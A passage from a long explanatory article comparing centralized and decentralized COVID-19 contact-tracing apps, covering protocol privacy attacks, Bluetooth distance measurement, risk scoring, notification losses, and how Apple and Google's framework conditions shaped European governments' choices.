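Publishing the source code gives only limited assurance. Morio and colleagues studied the French server's published code but could not be sure that the server ran it. ETSI likewise acknowledges that users cannot check whether an operator has deleted their data. Decentralized apps also rely on operators to discard internet addresses, but an operator who kept them would expose patients, not the people they had met.

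### The technical case for a server

ROBERT's designers had good reasons to accept these risks. The server never publishes anything about Lena, so a hobbyist who records codes on the tram has no public list to compare them with. He can still open an account for a single encounter, but a warning blocks that account from further queries. According to Vaudenay, a snoop with n accounts can therefore identify at most n patients. The operator can make accounts harder to get, or limit each person to one.

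Central scoring also gives health authorities feedback. When phones do the scoring, an authority can send them new settings but cannot see how many people a change will affect. Before lowering the warning threshold, an authority with ROBERT's exposure lists could count how many users the new threshold would warn. ETSI mentions further benefits, including earlier estimates of how many people each patient infects, a better chance of finding carriers without symptoms, and warnings for contacts of contacts.

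Some of these benefits conflict with the safeguards. An authority needs the signal strength and timing of many contacts to learn how to weight distance and duration, but ETSI requires the operator to destroy those data after processing. Warning contacts of contacts would require more data than ROBERT collects, because Jonas uploads nothing unless he tests positive himself.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that a server makes false reports easier to catch. Pranksters could pool the codes their phones have received and upload them all through whichever of them tests positive. Vaudenay thought the operator could refuse uploads with too many contacts, though he noted that ROBERT made contacts harder to count by sending each message separately.

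Morio and colleagues examined such attacks with Tamarin, a program that can prove whether a protocol has a given security property. They modeled ROBERT, DP-3T and Germany's Corona-Warn-App, and found 27 patterns of attack. ROBERT was more vulnerable to mass false alerts than the decentralized apps. An attacker only needs to collect codes by listening, then upload them through one infected person's phone or with a stolen authorization code. An attacker targeting the decentralized apps has to transmit to every victim for about ten minutes.

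Listening is much easier than transmitting. Morio and colleagues recount that researchers in the *Mind the GAP* tests picked up about 20 messages a minute at Frankfurt's main station but struggled to transmit reliably beyond ten meters with ordinary equipment. Morio and colleagues estimated that a dish antenna with a clear line of sight might receive codes from five kilometers away. Their own copy of the French server accepted an upload of more than a million codes.

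The real operator may have limited how many contacts a user could report, although the published code did not. Any such limit would still have to let a supermarket cashier report hundreds or thousands of contacts. ROBERT resists one kind of attack better than the Apple–Google framework does, because it rejects a message that someone rebroadcasts more than a few seconds late, while the Apple–Google framework allows two hours. On balance, a central server still made mass false alarms easier to cause. Someone who took over the server could warn every user without sending any Bluetooth signals.

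### Neighbors or the server

Vaudenay, a cryptographer at the Swiss university EPFL, compared centralized and decentralized systems in May 2020, a month after his critique of DP-3T. He concluded that centralized systems endanger the anonymity of all users, mainly if the authority is malicious, while decentralized systems endanger the anonymity of patients "against anyone." An attack on the central key would be disastrous but very hard to carry out, whereas recognizing a patient from the public list is easy but reveals little at a time.

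He judged decentralized systems clearly better at preventing tracking and centralized systems clearly better at hiding who is ill. He found that both can expose contacts, because a central server can reconstruct part of the contact graph and a public list can help an individual prove that a meeting took place. Someone who receives Lena's code on Monday could record a time-stamped commitment to it on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. Once her seed appears on the list, the record proves that the person had her code before it became public. The person could then use that proof for blackmail or in a lawsuit.

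Phones in decentralized systems also hold evidence for longer. A ROBERT phone can delete each of its own codes after broadcasting it, but a DP-3T phone keeps its seeds for about two weeks in case its owner has to report. In Vaudenay's example, a Bluetooth sensor picks up a code during a burglary, and the police then search suspects' phones for a match.

Vaudenay also argued that centralized apps would bring in more reports. People who care about privacy have more reason to avoid installing a centralized app than a decentralized one, but less reason to avoid reporting a positive test in it, because they do not publish their own codes. Anyone willing to report in a decentralized app would therefore report in a centralized one too, if they had installed it. He suspected that people who refused to install a centralized app would be too worried to report in a decentralized one, so their installations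 would add no reports. The argument depends on that suspicion, because someone who distrusts the government but doesn't mind what the neighbors find out would report only in a decentralized app.

Vaudenay declined to choose between centralized and decentralized systems. He likened the choice to "plague and cholera" and held that neither gave decent privacy protection.

The DP-3T team had answered Vaudenay's first critique on April 23. By his account, the team called the identification of patients through a single encounter "inherent to all contact tracing systems." This is true, but Vaudenay replied that a server can limit such attempts, while nobody can limit or even detect searches of a public list. DP-3T also published its own analyses of ROBERT and NTK and insisted that designs be public so that outsiders could verify their privacy claims. The team still preferred to accept scattered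 risks to patients rather than a central record of contacts.

The two sides partly disagreed about whom to trust. ETSI notes that regulators may find it easier to audit one central system than to catch many individual snoops across a country. It also notes that a central system is a tempting target for the government that runs it. People who trust regulators more than other individuals have reason to prefer ROBERT.

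Inria's researchers criticized both centralized and decentralized designs. In *ROBERT*, they objected that fully decentralized systems were hard to secure against malicious users. Castelluccia, Bielova and colleagues (2020), from the same Inria team, then proposed DESIRE, a redesign of ROBERT that moved most operations to the phones and promised "major privacy improvements." In DESIRE, Lena's and Jonas's phones use the codes they exchange to compute a secret token for that encounter. If Lena tests positive, she uploads her tokens, and the server compares them with those from Jonas's phone. At least on paper, the server can still calculate a risk score this way without a key to everyone's broadcasts. The tokens are also much harder to link to one another than a phone's codes in ROBERT, which all contain the same permanent identifier.

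Vaudenay considered another compromise, private set intersection, which lets two parties find out whether their lists overlap without showing each other the rest. The server would keep the patients' codes secret, and each phone would check its own records against them under encryption. He estimated that one version would take about a minute of processor time per check. Checking a million users once a day would require roughly 700 processors running continuously.

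The table below compares the four protocols, using the low-cost design for DP-3T. In all four, the health authority that confirms a test knows who the patient is, so the first row shows who else can find out or connect the diagnosis to the app's data.

| Fact | DP-3T | Apple–Google framework | ROBERT | BlueTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested positive | Anyone who recorded the patient's codes and can link them to a person | The same, but usually only with separate recording equipment | Someone who used an account near only one person; the server operator, if it links the upload to a user | The health authority, which requests the patient's log |
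| Who met whom | No central party; a contact's phone can match a patient's codes | No central party; the contact's operating system does the matching | The server operator, by pseudonym, if it keeps a patient's messages together | The health authority, by phone number, for patients who share their logs |
| Who is at risk | The person at risk | The person at risk | The person at risk, and the server operator by pseudonym | The health authority, which tells the person at risk |
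| Where people were | Anyone with several receivers, for patients who upload, across all the days they report | The same, but the published keys link sightings only within one day | Anyone with receivers and the server's key, for any user, by pseudonym | Anyone with receivers and the server's key, for any user; the health authority can add the phone number |

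## How a positive test became a warning

A matching identifier shows only that two phones were within radio range. Before Jonas could get a useful warning, someone had to confirm that Lena was infected, and software had to estimate how close the two had sat and whether that was close enough to matter. Centralized and decentralized apps both needed these steps and missed some contacts at each one.

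### Proving a diagnosis without giving a name

Countries already had their own ways of testing people and reporting results, so Troncoso and colleagues let each one decide how to authorize uploads. An app could also let users declare themselves infected, but the researchers strongly advised against this because a student who wanted to postpone an exam, for example, could send the whole class into quarantine.

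Most health authorities relied on one-time codes, which patients entered after a positive test to authorize the upload. Whoever issued the code knew the patient's name, but the warning system did not need it.

A patient can also give or sell such a code to someone else, who can then upload keys from a different phone. In lecture slides, Carmela Troncoso, the first author of the DP-3T white paper, described a cryptographic way to prevent this by tying the authorization to the data that the patient's phone is about to upload, so that it is useless on any other phone. But many health services lacked the digital systems for this and sent simple codes by phone, mail or text message.

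### Waiting for a code

A warning from Switzerland's app, SwissCovid, involved the testing laboratory, the physician who ordered the test, the contact tracers in one of 26 cantons, and a national hotline, according to *Challenges for Nontechnical Implementation of Digital Proximity Tracing During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The laboratory reported the positive result to the authorities. A tracer then contacted the patient and generated a code, called a CovidCode, which the patient entered to release the keys. People who got a warning were told to call the hotline, where staff decided whether to recommend quarantine.

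The tracers became a bottleneck when cases surged. *A Data-Driven Simulation of the Exposure Notification Cascade for Digital Contact Tracing* (Menges, Aschmann and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 537 of the 1,923 people who tested positive in the canton of Zurich in September 2020 used the app, and that 324 of those users (60 percent) entered a code. In the second half of October, only 37 percent did. Daily cases in Switzerland had risen from a few hundred to about 10,000, and the app, which was meant to relieve overworked tracers, had to wait for them. Both percentages are rough because nobody knew exactly how many patients had the app; the range for September is 40 to 97 percent. But the time between first symptoms and upload also grew, which is consistent with delays by the tracers.

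From November, laboratories and doctors could issue codes too. *Individual-Level Evaluation of the Exposure Notification Cascade* (Ballouz, Menges and colleagues, 2022) reports that in December Zurich linked the code to an online form in which patients listed their contacts. Patients therefore had to deal with a request for information that the app did not need.

Germany's app could receive results directly from laboratories. Users could also verify a positive test with a teleTAN, a code they got by calling a hotline, according to a German government glossary (2020). After 100 days, laboratories had delivered 1.2 million results through the app, according to the German government's *People want it, it works, it is helping*. But only about 5,000 users had shared a positive result, half of those who could have, the health minister acknowledged in Reuters' *Upload your coronavirus test results,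 German app users urged* (2020).

The app launched in England without a connection to some laboratories, so it could not accept results from tests handled by the National Health Service (NHS) and Public Health England. On one day that week, those made up 61,481 of 210,375 tests, or 29 percent, according to City A.M.'s *NHS Covid-19 app unable to accept a third of test results*. Even users whose results reached the app did not always warn others. In *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) estimated that 40 to 55 percent of users who tested positive agreed to contact tracing. The contacts of those who agreed usually got a warning within four hours.

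### Estimating distance from signal strength

Jonas's phone estimates how close Lena was by taking the transmission strength included in her phone's broadcasts and subtracting the signal strength it received. The difference, called attenuation, is measured in decibels (dB). A low value suggests the phones were close together. Phones using the Apple–Google framework broadcast about four times a second but listened only about every four minutes, so a 15-minute encounter produced around three measurements.

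Leith and Farrell (2020), in *Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection*, tested the framework on a Dublin tram. They gave seven people the same model of Android phone, seated them at set positions and had them use the phones for 15 minutes as commuters would. The participants then swapped seats for a second run and again for a third, in which two of them kept their phones in their pockets. The three runs produced data for 108 pairs of phone positions, about half of them less than two meters apart.

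Attenuation was only weakly related to distance. When Leith and Farrell moved two phones apart along the tram's aisle, it rose until they were 1.5 meters apart, stayed about level to 2.5 meters, jumped at three meters and then fell, probably because the tram's metal walls, floor and ceiling reflect radio waves. They then applied the rules that three countries' apps used in June 2020.

| App | When the app would warn | Pairs within 2 m flagged | Pairs farther apart flagged |
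|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss | Minutes below 50 dB, plus half the minutes between 50 and 55 dB, exceed 15 | 0% | 0% |
| German | Minutes below 55 dB, plus half the minutes between 55 and 63 dB, exceed 10 | 9% | 9% |
| Italian | Minutes below 73 dB exceed 15 | About 50% | About 50% |

The paper's abstract also reports zero for the German app, but that result is for a 15-minute limit, and the app used ten. None of the rules did better than picking passengers at random. The Swiss and Italian rules were hard to trigger in this test because each run lasted only 15 minutes and one weak measurement could keep a pair below the limit. But longer runs would not have fixed the main problem, because when Leith and Farrell lowered the Italian limit to ten minutes, the rule flagged 80 percent of the close pairs and also 80 percent of the distant ones.

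Leith and Farrell (2021) got similar results in a companion test on a parked double-decker bus. All 60 pairs of phones were within two meters for 15 minutes, and the Swiss rule flagged none of them. A looser rule flagged 5 percent of pairs, or 8 percent with a ten-minute threshold. Because no pair was farther apart, the test could not measure false alarms.

On both vehicles, the attenuation often rose or fell by 10 dB when different people used the phones in the same seats. Ten decibels is a tenfold change in power, which in open space equals roughly a threefold change in distance. A hand or body in the way could therefore make a neighbor seem several rows away.

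Trams and buses are unusually difficult places for Bluetooth, and these tests used few people and only Android phones. Still, public transport was one of the places where an app should have helped most.

### What later calibration changed

The zeros for the Swiss app were partly the result of cautious limits. DP-3T explained that it had set them to reduce false alarms because Apple and Google had not finished calibrating the measurements across phone models. Calibration can correct for a phone with a weak antenna but, as Leith and Farrell pointed out, not for how people hold their phones or for signals reflecting off walls.

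A fall 2020 update to the framework, which England and Wales adopted in October, helped reduce some of the remaining noise. According to *How the NHS COVID-19 app is making the most of cutting-edge ...* (2020), a government blog post, the update gave the app the timing of successive signals as well as their strength. People do not jump back and forth by several meters between signals, so statistical smoothing can discount sudden changes caused by echoes. The post reports fewer alerts to low-risk people than in the August pilot and no loss of alerts to high-risk people, but gives no error rates.

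The Alan Turing Institute estimated that the pilot version of the app would detect 69 percent of contacts within two meters for at least 15 minutes, with a "false positive rate" of 45 percent, according to the University of Oxford's *Latest version of COVID-19 contact tracing app ready for testing* (2020). That term normally means the percentage of people who were not close contacts who would still get a warning, but David Bonsall, a scientific adviser to the project, discussed the 45 percent as a share of all notifications.

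Suppose 100 people were close contacts and 300 others were nearby but not close. The app would send 69 correct warnings under either interpretation, but it would send 135 false ones on the usual definition and about 56 on Bonsall's reading. Bonsall added that people just outside the two-meter limit might still have caught the virus, so warning them was not necessarily useless.

### Risk scores and thresholds

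Distance alone does not determine risk. Murphy, Kumar and Serghiou (2021), in *Risk score learning for COVID-19 contact tracing apps*, set out the score that most health authorities using the Apple–Google framework adopted:

risk score = minutes of contact × weight for attenuation × weight for infectiousness

The health authority divides attenuation into four bands and gives each a weight. It also sets weights for "standard" and "high" infectiousness, levels that depend on how long before or after the first symptoms the contact took place. A third level, "none," always counts as zero. Apple and Google used these broad levels because they considered it a security risk to send the exact number of days. The app multiplies the minutes in each band by that band's weight, adds the results, multiplies the total by the infectiousness weight, and warns the user if the result exceeds a threshold.

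The app for England and Wales used a variant that is easy to calculate by hand. *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2023) scaled the app's score so that 15 minutes at two meters from someone of standard infectiousness equals 1. Beyond one meter, risk falls with the square of the distance. High infectiousness multiplies the score by 2.5. In 2021 the threshold for a warning was 1.11.

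If Jonas sat two meters from Lena for 20 minutes and her infectiousness was standard, his score would be 20/15, or 1.33, and he would get a warning. At three meters, his score would be 0.59, too low for a warning. If her infectiousness was high, the same three-meter contact would score 1.48 and trigger one. A 10 dB error in measured attenuation could change the score more than distance and infectiousness combined. If the app converted attenuation to distance as in open space, a reading 10 dB too high would cut the two-meter score from 1.33 to 0.13.

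A threshold can reduce one kind of error only by allowing more of the other. In an invented example, ten app users were near Lena. The four who were close contacts scored 4.0, 2.2, 1.3 and 0.7. The other six scored 1.8, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the 1.8 was due to a reflected signal.

| Threshold | Close contacts warned | Close contacts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
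| 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The best row depends on how an authority weighs an infection that isn't detected in time against days of needless quarantine, so calculation alone can't identify it. Authorities could also change that judgment as the epidemic developed, as England's did when it lowered its threshold in October 2020. Better measurements improve the available choices by separating the two groups' scores. On the Dublin tram, the scores hardly differed, so a looser rule warned more people in both groups.

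Ferretti and colleagues later evaluated the English score by checking which of 7 million contacts, notified by the app between April 2021 and February 2022, went on to report a positive test. The estimated chance of infection rose almost exactly in proportion to the score. This is compatible with the tram results, because errors that ruin an individual estimate can average out over millions of contacts. Duration, which does not depend on precise distance, was also the more important predictor. The best predictions for individuals were still modest. Given one infected and one uninfected contact, they would rank the infected one higher about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

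The results also showed a weakness in the English rule. The app divided each encounter into windows of up to 30 minutes and warned the user only if a single window exceeded the threshold. Someone who spent eight hours three meters from a colleague of standard infectiousness would have scored 0.89 in every window, below the threshold, and received no warning. Yet half the transmissions the app detected came from contacts lasting six hours or more.

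Most notified contacts were much shorter, with a median of 40 minutes. Ferretti and colleagues calculated that a one-hour minimum would have kept more than 80 percent of the benefit of tracing while notifying fewer than half as many people. Their data left out contacts below the app's threshold, so the researchers could not estimate how many infections a lower threshold would have caught.

### How the losses multiply

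Each step leaves fewer contacts who can benefit from the next. Ballouz and colleagues measured some of these losses in Zurich between August 2020 and January 2021 by surveying patients and contacts whom manual tracers had found. Of 130 patients with the app, 122 received a code and 113 entered it. Those 113 patients had 135 contacts in the study who also used the app, but only 79 of these contacts received a warning.

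The other 56 contacts may have gone without a warning for reasons besides Bluetooth. Some people may have left their phones elsewhere, and some patients may have installed the app after the encounter or wrongly said they had entered the code. Only 4 of 15 contacts exposed at work got a warning, compared with 41 of 67 exposed elsewhere outside the home. Coworkers may have shared a room without being close enough for long enough to meet the app's threshold for a warning.

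The table below follows 10,000 close contacts of infected people through the whole chain. The inputs marked "illustrative" are assumptions, and the others come from Ballouz and colleagues.

| Step | Share | Contacts remaining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The infected person takes a test | 50% | 5,000 | Illustrative |
| The infected person has the app | 30% | 1,500 | Illustrative |
| The infected person receives a code | 94% | 1,410 | 122 of 130 |
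| The infected person enters the code | 93% | 1,311 | 113 of 122 |
| The contact has the app | 30% | 393 | Illustrative |
| The contact's phone gives a warning | 59% | 232 | 79 of 135 |
| The contact acts on the warning | 78% | 181 | 14 of 18 |

Fewer than 2 percent of the contacts receive a warning and act on it. App use matters most because both people need the app, so doubling it to 60 percent would quadruple the number who do so, to about 724. Perfect detection would raise the number to about 307, and perfect delivery and entry of codes would raise it to about 207. But code failures can lower it far more than these inputs suggest. If only 37 percent of patients with the app entered a code, as Menges and colleagues estimated for late October, the number would fall to about 77.

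The study's figures for codes are probably too favorable for Zurich as a whole. About two thirds of its participants used the app, compared with an estimated 28 percent of all Zurich patients that September, so the study attracted unusually keen users. The table may err in the other direction, because it assumes that contacts of app users are no more likely than anyone else to have the app, though friends and families often make such choices together.

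The evidence for the last step comes from just 18 people whom the app warned before a manual tracer reached them. Twelve of them took a test and seven called the hotline, including some who did both. The other 61 warnings arrived after the tracer had called, when most of the recipients were already in quarantine. The study could not include strangers whom no tracer ever found, who would have had no warning except the app's, even if it came late.

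Acting on a warning also did not necessarily mean staying home. Menges and colleagues estimated that 1,374 people in Zurich received warnings in September 2020. The hotline took 722 calls and recommended quarantine in 170 of them. Quarantine after an app warning was voluntary, and people who chose it got no compensation for lost pay, according to *Using Venn Diagrams to Evaluate Digital Contact Tracing*. In a Spanish experiment that Ballouz and colleagues cite, only 10 percent of notified people called a hotline. If the last row used that figure, 23 of the 10,000 contacts would remain.

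## Why governments objected and how Apple and Google settled the dispute

A contact-tracing app has to exchange codes all day, even while the phone is locked. On an iPhone it can do this only with Apple's permission, which Apple refused to give to apps built around a central server. Scientists, ministers and privacy campaigners argued about such servers throughout the spring of 2020, but Apple's refusal probably had more influence than their arguments on which apps most of Europe got.

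### The split in PEPP-PT

PEPP-PT, the European project behind ROBERT, began as a way for members to share work. Fraser (2025) recalls in *Witness Statement of Professor Christophe Fraser* that they exchanged source code and results from experiments in which volunteers acted out social situations with their phones. Fraser, an Oxford epidemiologist, had helped write the March proposal for a tracing app and was advising the British government on its own app.

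Hans-Christian Boos, the German entrepreneur who founded PEPP-PT, wanted to offer governments both centralized and decentralized protocols. "Our opinion is that countries need to be able to choose," he said on April 17 (Meyer, 2020, *Controversy around privacy splits Europe's push to build COVID-19 contact-tracing apps*).

By then the DP-3T team doubted that PEPP-PT still meant to offer their protocol. The day before, according to CoinDesk, PEPP-PT had removed every mention of DP-3T from its website without warning the team. It had also promised to publish its own documents on the 17th, but posted only one short PDF and removed it after about five minutes. Cryptographers who read the PDF found it too vague to assess. That evening Kenneth Paterson, a cryptographer at ETH Zurich, asked Boos to remove the university's name from the project. EPFL and Belgium's KU Leuven left too. Troncoso said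 the team could not belong to an organization "that is not transparent on how decisions are made." PEPP-PT apologized for its communication and published a full set of documents the next day.

Michael Veale, a digital-rights lecturer at University College London who worked on DP-3T, also objected on technical grounds that PEPP-PT's server issued the codes that phones broadcast, so its operator could hide a marker in the codes of a chosen group. People in that group would not notice the marker, but police with receivers might detect it.

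On Monday, April 20, more than 300 academics from over 25 countries released the *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing* (2020), dated the day before. It does not name PEPP-PT, but James Larus, a dean at EPFL who helped draft it, told CoinDesk that it clearly referred to PEPP-PT and ROBERT. The signatories wanted governments to reject "without further discussion" any system that could reconstruct whom people had met. They asked for four rules:

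- Apps serve only to contain COVID-19 and collect no more data than that requires.
- Developers publish the protocols and code, including any parts that companies supply.
- Where several designs would work, developers choose the most private one, unless they can justify another and set an end date for it.
- People use the apps voluntarily, and operators can switch the systems off and delete the data after the crisis.

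The signatories argued partly on principle and partly on practical grounds. They wrote that a surveillance system "would catastrophically hamper trust in and acceptance of such an application." Larus made the same point, arguing that because the apps were voluntary, their makers had to convince the public. The signatories cited no survey or trial to support this prediction, but they did have political backing. The European Parliament had voted by a large majority three days earlier to demand "that all storage of data be decentralised."

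They also applauded Apple and Google for building tools for decentralized apps and complained that supporters of centralized systems were pressing the companies to allow more data collection.

### What governments wanted from a server

According to *Witness Statement of Matthew Gould* (Gould, 2025), the board of Britain's app project decided at its first meeting, on March 17, that the app should both advise people on whether to isolate and produce data for health service planners and epidemiologists. Gould ran NHSX, the health service's digital technology unit. He told Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic that anonymized data from the app would have had "enormous value" for following how the virus spread, and would also have helped officials understand the effects of policy changes. The first version of the app let the government see an anonymized map of how the virus was spreading.

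Epidemiologists wanted contact data for more specific purposes. Fraser's group thought that records of who met whom could help authorities understand and respond to superspreading, in which a few people infect many others. The group also wanted the app to start with an estimated risk score and correct it within a few weeks as evidence came in. The score would account for whether people had met indoors. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute showed that phones could detect this, but Fraser said privacy considerations ruled out measuring it. Those considerations also stopped phones from passing on most other details of a contact.

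Ieva Ilves wrote in the *Guardian* in June 2020 that "the absence of transmission data limits the scope of analysis." Better analysis, she suggested, might eventually let authorities replace broad restrictions with limits on those more likely to spread the virus, so that most people could work and travel.

Governments also lost some freedom to change how their apps worked. Under the Apple–Google framework, an authority could set weights and thresholds, but the companies decided how phones took the measurements and required apps to confirm a positive diagnosis before warning anyone. Britain's first app, which NHSX tested on the Isle of Wight in May 2020, had sent warnings as soon as a user reported symptoms. Over about three weeks, 1,524 people reported symptoms and 1,188 others received warnings. Manual tracers on the island, working from 160 reported cases, notified 163 people in the same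 period.

Those figures show how many more people an app could reach, and how much sooner, without waiting for tests, but not how many of the 1,188 had met anyone with COVID-19. Fraser, a scientist working for the government, concluded from the trial that a national app should rely on test results, which agreed with the companies' rule.

In *NHS COVID 19 App*, a briefing to ministers, officials Gould and Bailie (2020) also warned that because decentralized apps did not share user data, "it will be difficult to evaluate their efficacy."

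These are serious objections, but a central server did not guarantee that the right people would see the data. Fraser says that, to his knowledge, nobody on the app team had access to data from the Isle of Wight app. Gould says that NHSX shared data from the trial with its technical teams, ministers, the island and the public. Whichever account is right, Fraser's group had to evaluate the trial without the app's data, using testing and manual tracing records instead. When NHSX asked the group to compare centralized and decentralized designs, it saw possible benefits in the contact records but put public trust and uptake first.

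### How Apple's limit became a lever

Apple restricts what an iPhone app can do over Bluetooth when it is not open on the screen. According to Silicon Republic's *Apple's refusal to budge sees Germany favour decentralised contact tracing* (2020), without an exception, users of a PEPP-PT app would have had to keep their iPhones unlocked with the app open, which would have drained the battery.

The Apple–Google framework avoids the limit because the operating system itself exchanges the codes. A health authority's app only has to turn the system on, fetch the list of patients' keys and show warnings. But Apple and Google decided which apps could use the framework. When they announced it on April 10, they told the British government that apps would need a decentralized design and could not use location data. Buzzell (2020), in *Public Goods From Private Data*, lists further conditions. Each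 country could have only one app, the app could use no data about contacts except Bluetooth measurements from the framework, and it could not send those data to a central server. The companies could disable or remove it at any time. (They applied the first rule with some flexibility, since Scotland and Northern Ireland had apps separate from the one for England and Wales.)

A government that wanted a server could therefore turn down the framework, but its app would then work poorly on iPhones. Apple did not have to ban centralized apps, because it could leave an existing restriction in place and offer a way around it to governments that accepted the conditions.

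Hoepman (2021), in *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework*, suggests that Apple and Google may have acted defensively, fearing that governments would otherwise force them to open Bluetooth to any tracing app, however intrusive. Buzzell adds that a design that protected privacy let them cooperate with health authorities, and so avoid regulation, without losing their customers' trust.

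### Germany changes course

Germany had supported PEPP-PT and favored a central server. On April 26, six days after the academics released their statement, Health Minister Jens Spahn and Helge Braun, who ran the chancellor's office, announced a "strongly decentralised" app instead. They said they wanted an app that would be ready soon and have "strong acceptance from the public and civil society," as quoted in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Germany's epic corona-tracing debate*. The country's information security office had also found 49 errors in PEPP-PT's Android app.

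A senior government source told Reuters more bluntly that Germany had no choice because Apple would not change the iPhone's settings. Apple and Google together supplied the software for about 99 percent of the country's smartphones, and critics accused the government of being alarmingly dependent on them.

The two explanations could both be true, and both fit the timing. An anonymous official might also have preferred to blame Apple rather than admit that the critics had a point. The British decision is easier to check because the public inquiry has published internal documents and sworn statements about it.

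### Britain builds both apps

NHSX began its trial on the Isle of Wight on May 5 and the next day started work on a second app, based on the Apple–Google framework. It then field-tested both apps repeatedly. Gould and Bailie reported the results on June 15, in the briefing that warned about evaluation.

| Measure | First app, centralized | Second app, Apple–Google framework |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts detected, Android | 69% | 99% |
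| Contacts detected, iPhone | 4% | 99% |
| Distance | Average error of about 0.5 m with a new algorithm, on simulated data | No estimate in meters, only a score based on signal attenuation |
| Duration of a 12-to-13-minute contact | Varied between phones and often came out too short | Usually recorded as 15 minutes |
| Expected release | Early July | Mid-August |

iPhones running the first app sent out codes but failed to receive other phones' codes. This was especially damaging in a centralized design, because a patient with an iPhone would have had almost nothing to upload. About half of Britain's smartphones were iPhones, so by a simple average of the two detection rates, 69 and 4 percent, the app would have caught about 37 percent of contacts.

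BBC News' *UK virus-tracing app switches to Apple-Google model* gives the same figures for the second app and for the first app on iPhones, but about 75 percent for the first app on Android phones. The difference may come from an expected fix, since the developers told ministers that they could add about five percentage points by solving a problem with Huawei phones.

Neither app was good enough to release. The second app sometimes could not tell a phone in a pocket one meter away from a phone in a hand three meters away. Gould and Bailie thought that Apple and Google could improve the distance estimates, while repeated attempts to fix the first app on iPhones had failed. They recommended the second app even though they expected it to take about six weeks longer.

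Health Secretary Matt Hancock announced the change on June 18. "Our app won't work, because Apple won't change their system," he said in *Health and Social Care Secretary's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020). He added that the government's app could measure distance, but the companies' version could not measure it well enough. The government acknowledged in its press release, *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced*, that Apple and Google had offered their framework only "if a number of conditions were met."

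Hancock was right about iPhones but overstated how well his own app worked. Its good distance results came from simulated data. It also missed 31 percent of contacts on Android phones, so Apple's restriction was not its only problem.

Privacy played a smaller part in the decision. Gould says officials considered it but put technical performance first. Simon Thompson, the manager who took over the app that June, recalls a June 5 letter in which the data protection regulator's concerns about the first app were still unresolved (*Witness Statement of Simon Thompson*, 2025). One was that users could not exercise their legal right to see the data held on them. Fraser, who took no part in the decision, lists privacy among five likely considerations, along with the companies' backing, the difficulty of measuring distance, the iPhone fault, and perhaps a preference for one contractor over another.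 When NHSX asked him to model an app that could not connect iPhones to each other, he recommended switching at once.

It is unclear whether Apple's restriction made a centralized British app impossible or only difficult. By June, Australia had raised the iPhone detection rate of its own centralized app to between 25 and 50 percent. In August, members of Britain's original team claimed they had solved the first app's technical problems. Thompson forwarded their message to his superior and continued with the second app.

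### France keeps its server

France asked Apple and Google to support a centralized app, and they refused. Britain still sided with France in the dispute. Gould spoke with French officials on April 30, and on May 25 he met Cédric O, France's digital minister, to compare plans. Within a month, Britain had switched from a centralized to a decentralized design. Denmark, Italy and Poland also made that switch.

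France released its app without the framework. French officials argued that controlling the data would give them more insight into the virus and protect national sovereignty, VentureBeat reported. French politicians also objected that governments, not phone makers, should decide how a country traces infections.

This independence had drawbacks. Gould and Bailie told ministers that most countries with centralized apps were reporting problems, particularly on iPhones. France's app also could not easily exchange warnings with its neighbors' apps. In June, as borders were reopening, the European Commission had member states agree on a common technical standard, but the standard covered only decentralized apps. Margrethe Vestager, a vice president of the Commission, told the French parliament that linking centralized and decentralized apps was "somewhat more tricky."

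So a determined government could refuse Apple's and Google's conditions. Most governments decided that a central server was not worth a worse app.

### Two companies and public-health policy

Unlike an elected government, Apple and Google do not answer to voters and a parliament for health policy. Hoepman, a Dutch computer scientist, argues that their control over phones allowed them "to set the terms and conditions, without any form of oversight." A minister who thought the conditions would lead to deaths could complain, as Hancock did, but had nobody to appeal to.

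Buzzell goes further and reads the framework as a theory of how much power a public health authority should have. By his account, its design treats data as private property and governments as adversaries of their citizens, and it leaves health authorities with emergency powers "limited by individual consent and considerable corporate influence." Manual tracing works on different assumptions. Health authorities have long been able to compel people to provide information about their contacts, and even America's strict medical privacy law lets them see protected records.

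Buzzell also describes a paradox. An intrusive health measure is justified only if it works, and privacy limits can make an app work less well. Loosening the limits might improve the app's predictions but would scare users away, and an app with few users also fails. To resolve this, he proposes treating data combined from millions of people as a public resource that a government holds in trust, as it does the broadcast spectrum.

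Buzzell partly acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with manual tracing. Tracers begin asking questions when someone falls ill, but an app records everyone's contacts all the time, and most of those people never face any particular risk. Accepting a power for use on a few thousand patients does not automatically justify using it on a whole population. Buzzell also expects more data to make the apps more accurate. Knowing whether people met indoors may help, but GPS locations would have added little on trains and in shops. He would trust the limits in emergency health laws to restrain governments, but Singapore's police later gained access to contact-tracing data for criminal investigations.

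The companies and their supporters denied that Silicon Valley had invented the policy. Google told BBC News that it and Apple had consulted public health experts around the world, including in Britain. Veale called their system "in a way" home-grown, since it came out of research by European universities. The European Parliament's vote complicates the sovereignty argument, because the companies were enforcing a design that elected representatives had endorsed, even though several governments opposed it.

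But this defense addresses what the policy was, not who had the power to impose it. Apple and Google could have used the same control over phones to require central servers.

### What holds the limits in place

Supporters of decentralized apps answered that a later government could break a promise about how a central database would be used, so the way to prevent misuse was not to create the database. The academics' statement therefore asked for systems that were private by design and did not rely on a trustworthy manager.

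Hoepman tested the Apple–Google framework against that standard and found a gap. When an app asks the phone to compare its records with the list of patients' keys, the phone returns a risk score. The framework doesn't stop the app from sending that score to a server with something that identifies the user. The health authority would then know who was at risk and could call them, as in a centralized system. The phone's owner must consent before it releases their keys, but not before it checks for matches.

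A malicious app could also find out which patient someone had met by checking a few patients' keys one at a time. The phone slows this down by allowing only six checks a day, but on Android, accounts that health authorities used for testing could make a million a day.

The companies' conditions thus rest on different kinds of protection, as the table shows.

| Condition | What enforces it |
|---|---|
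| The app cannot read the codes received from other phones | The operating system |
| The app cannot take the owner's keys without consent | The operating system, though an app could trick the owner into agreeing |
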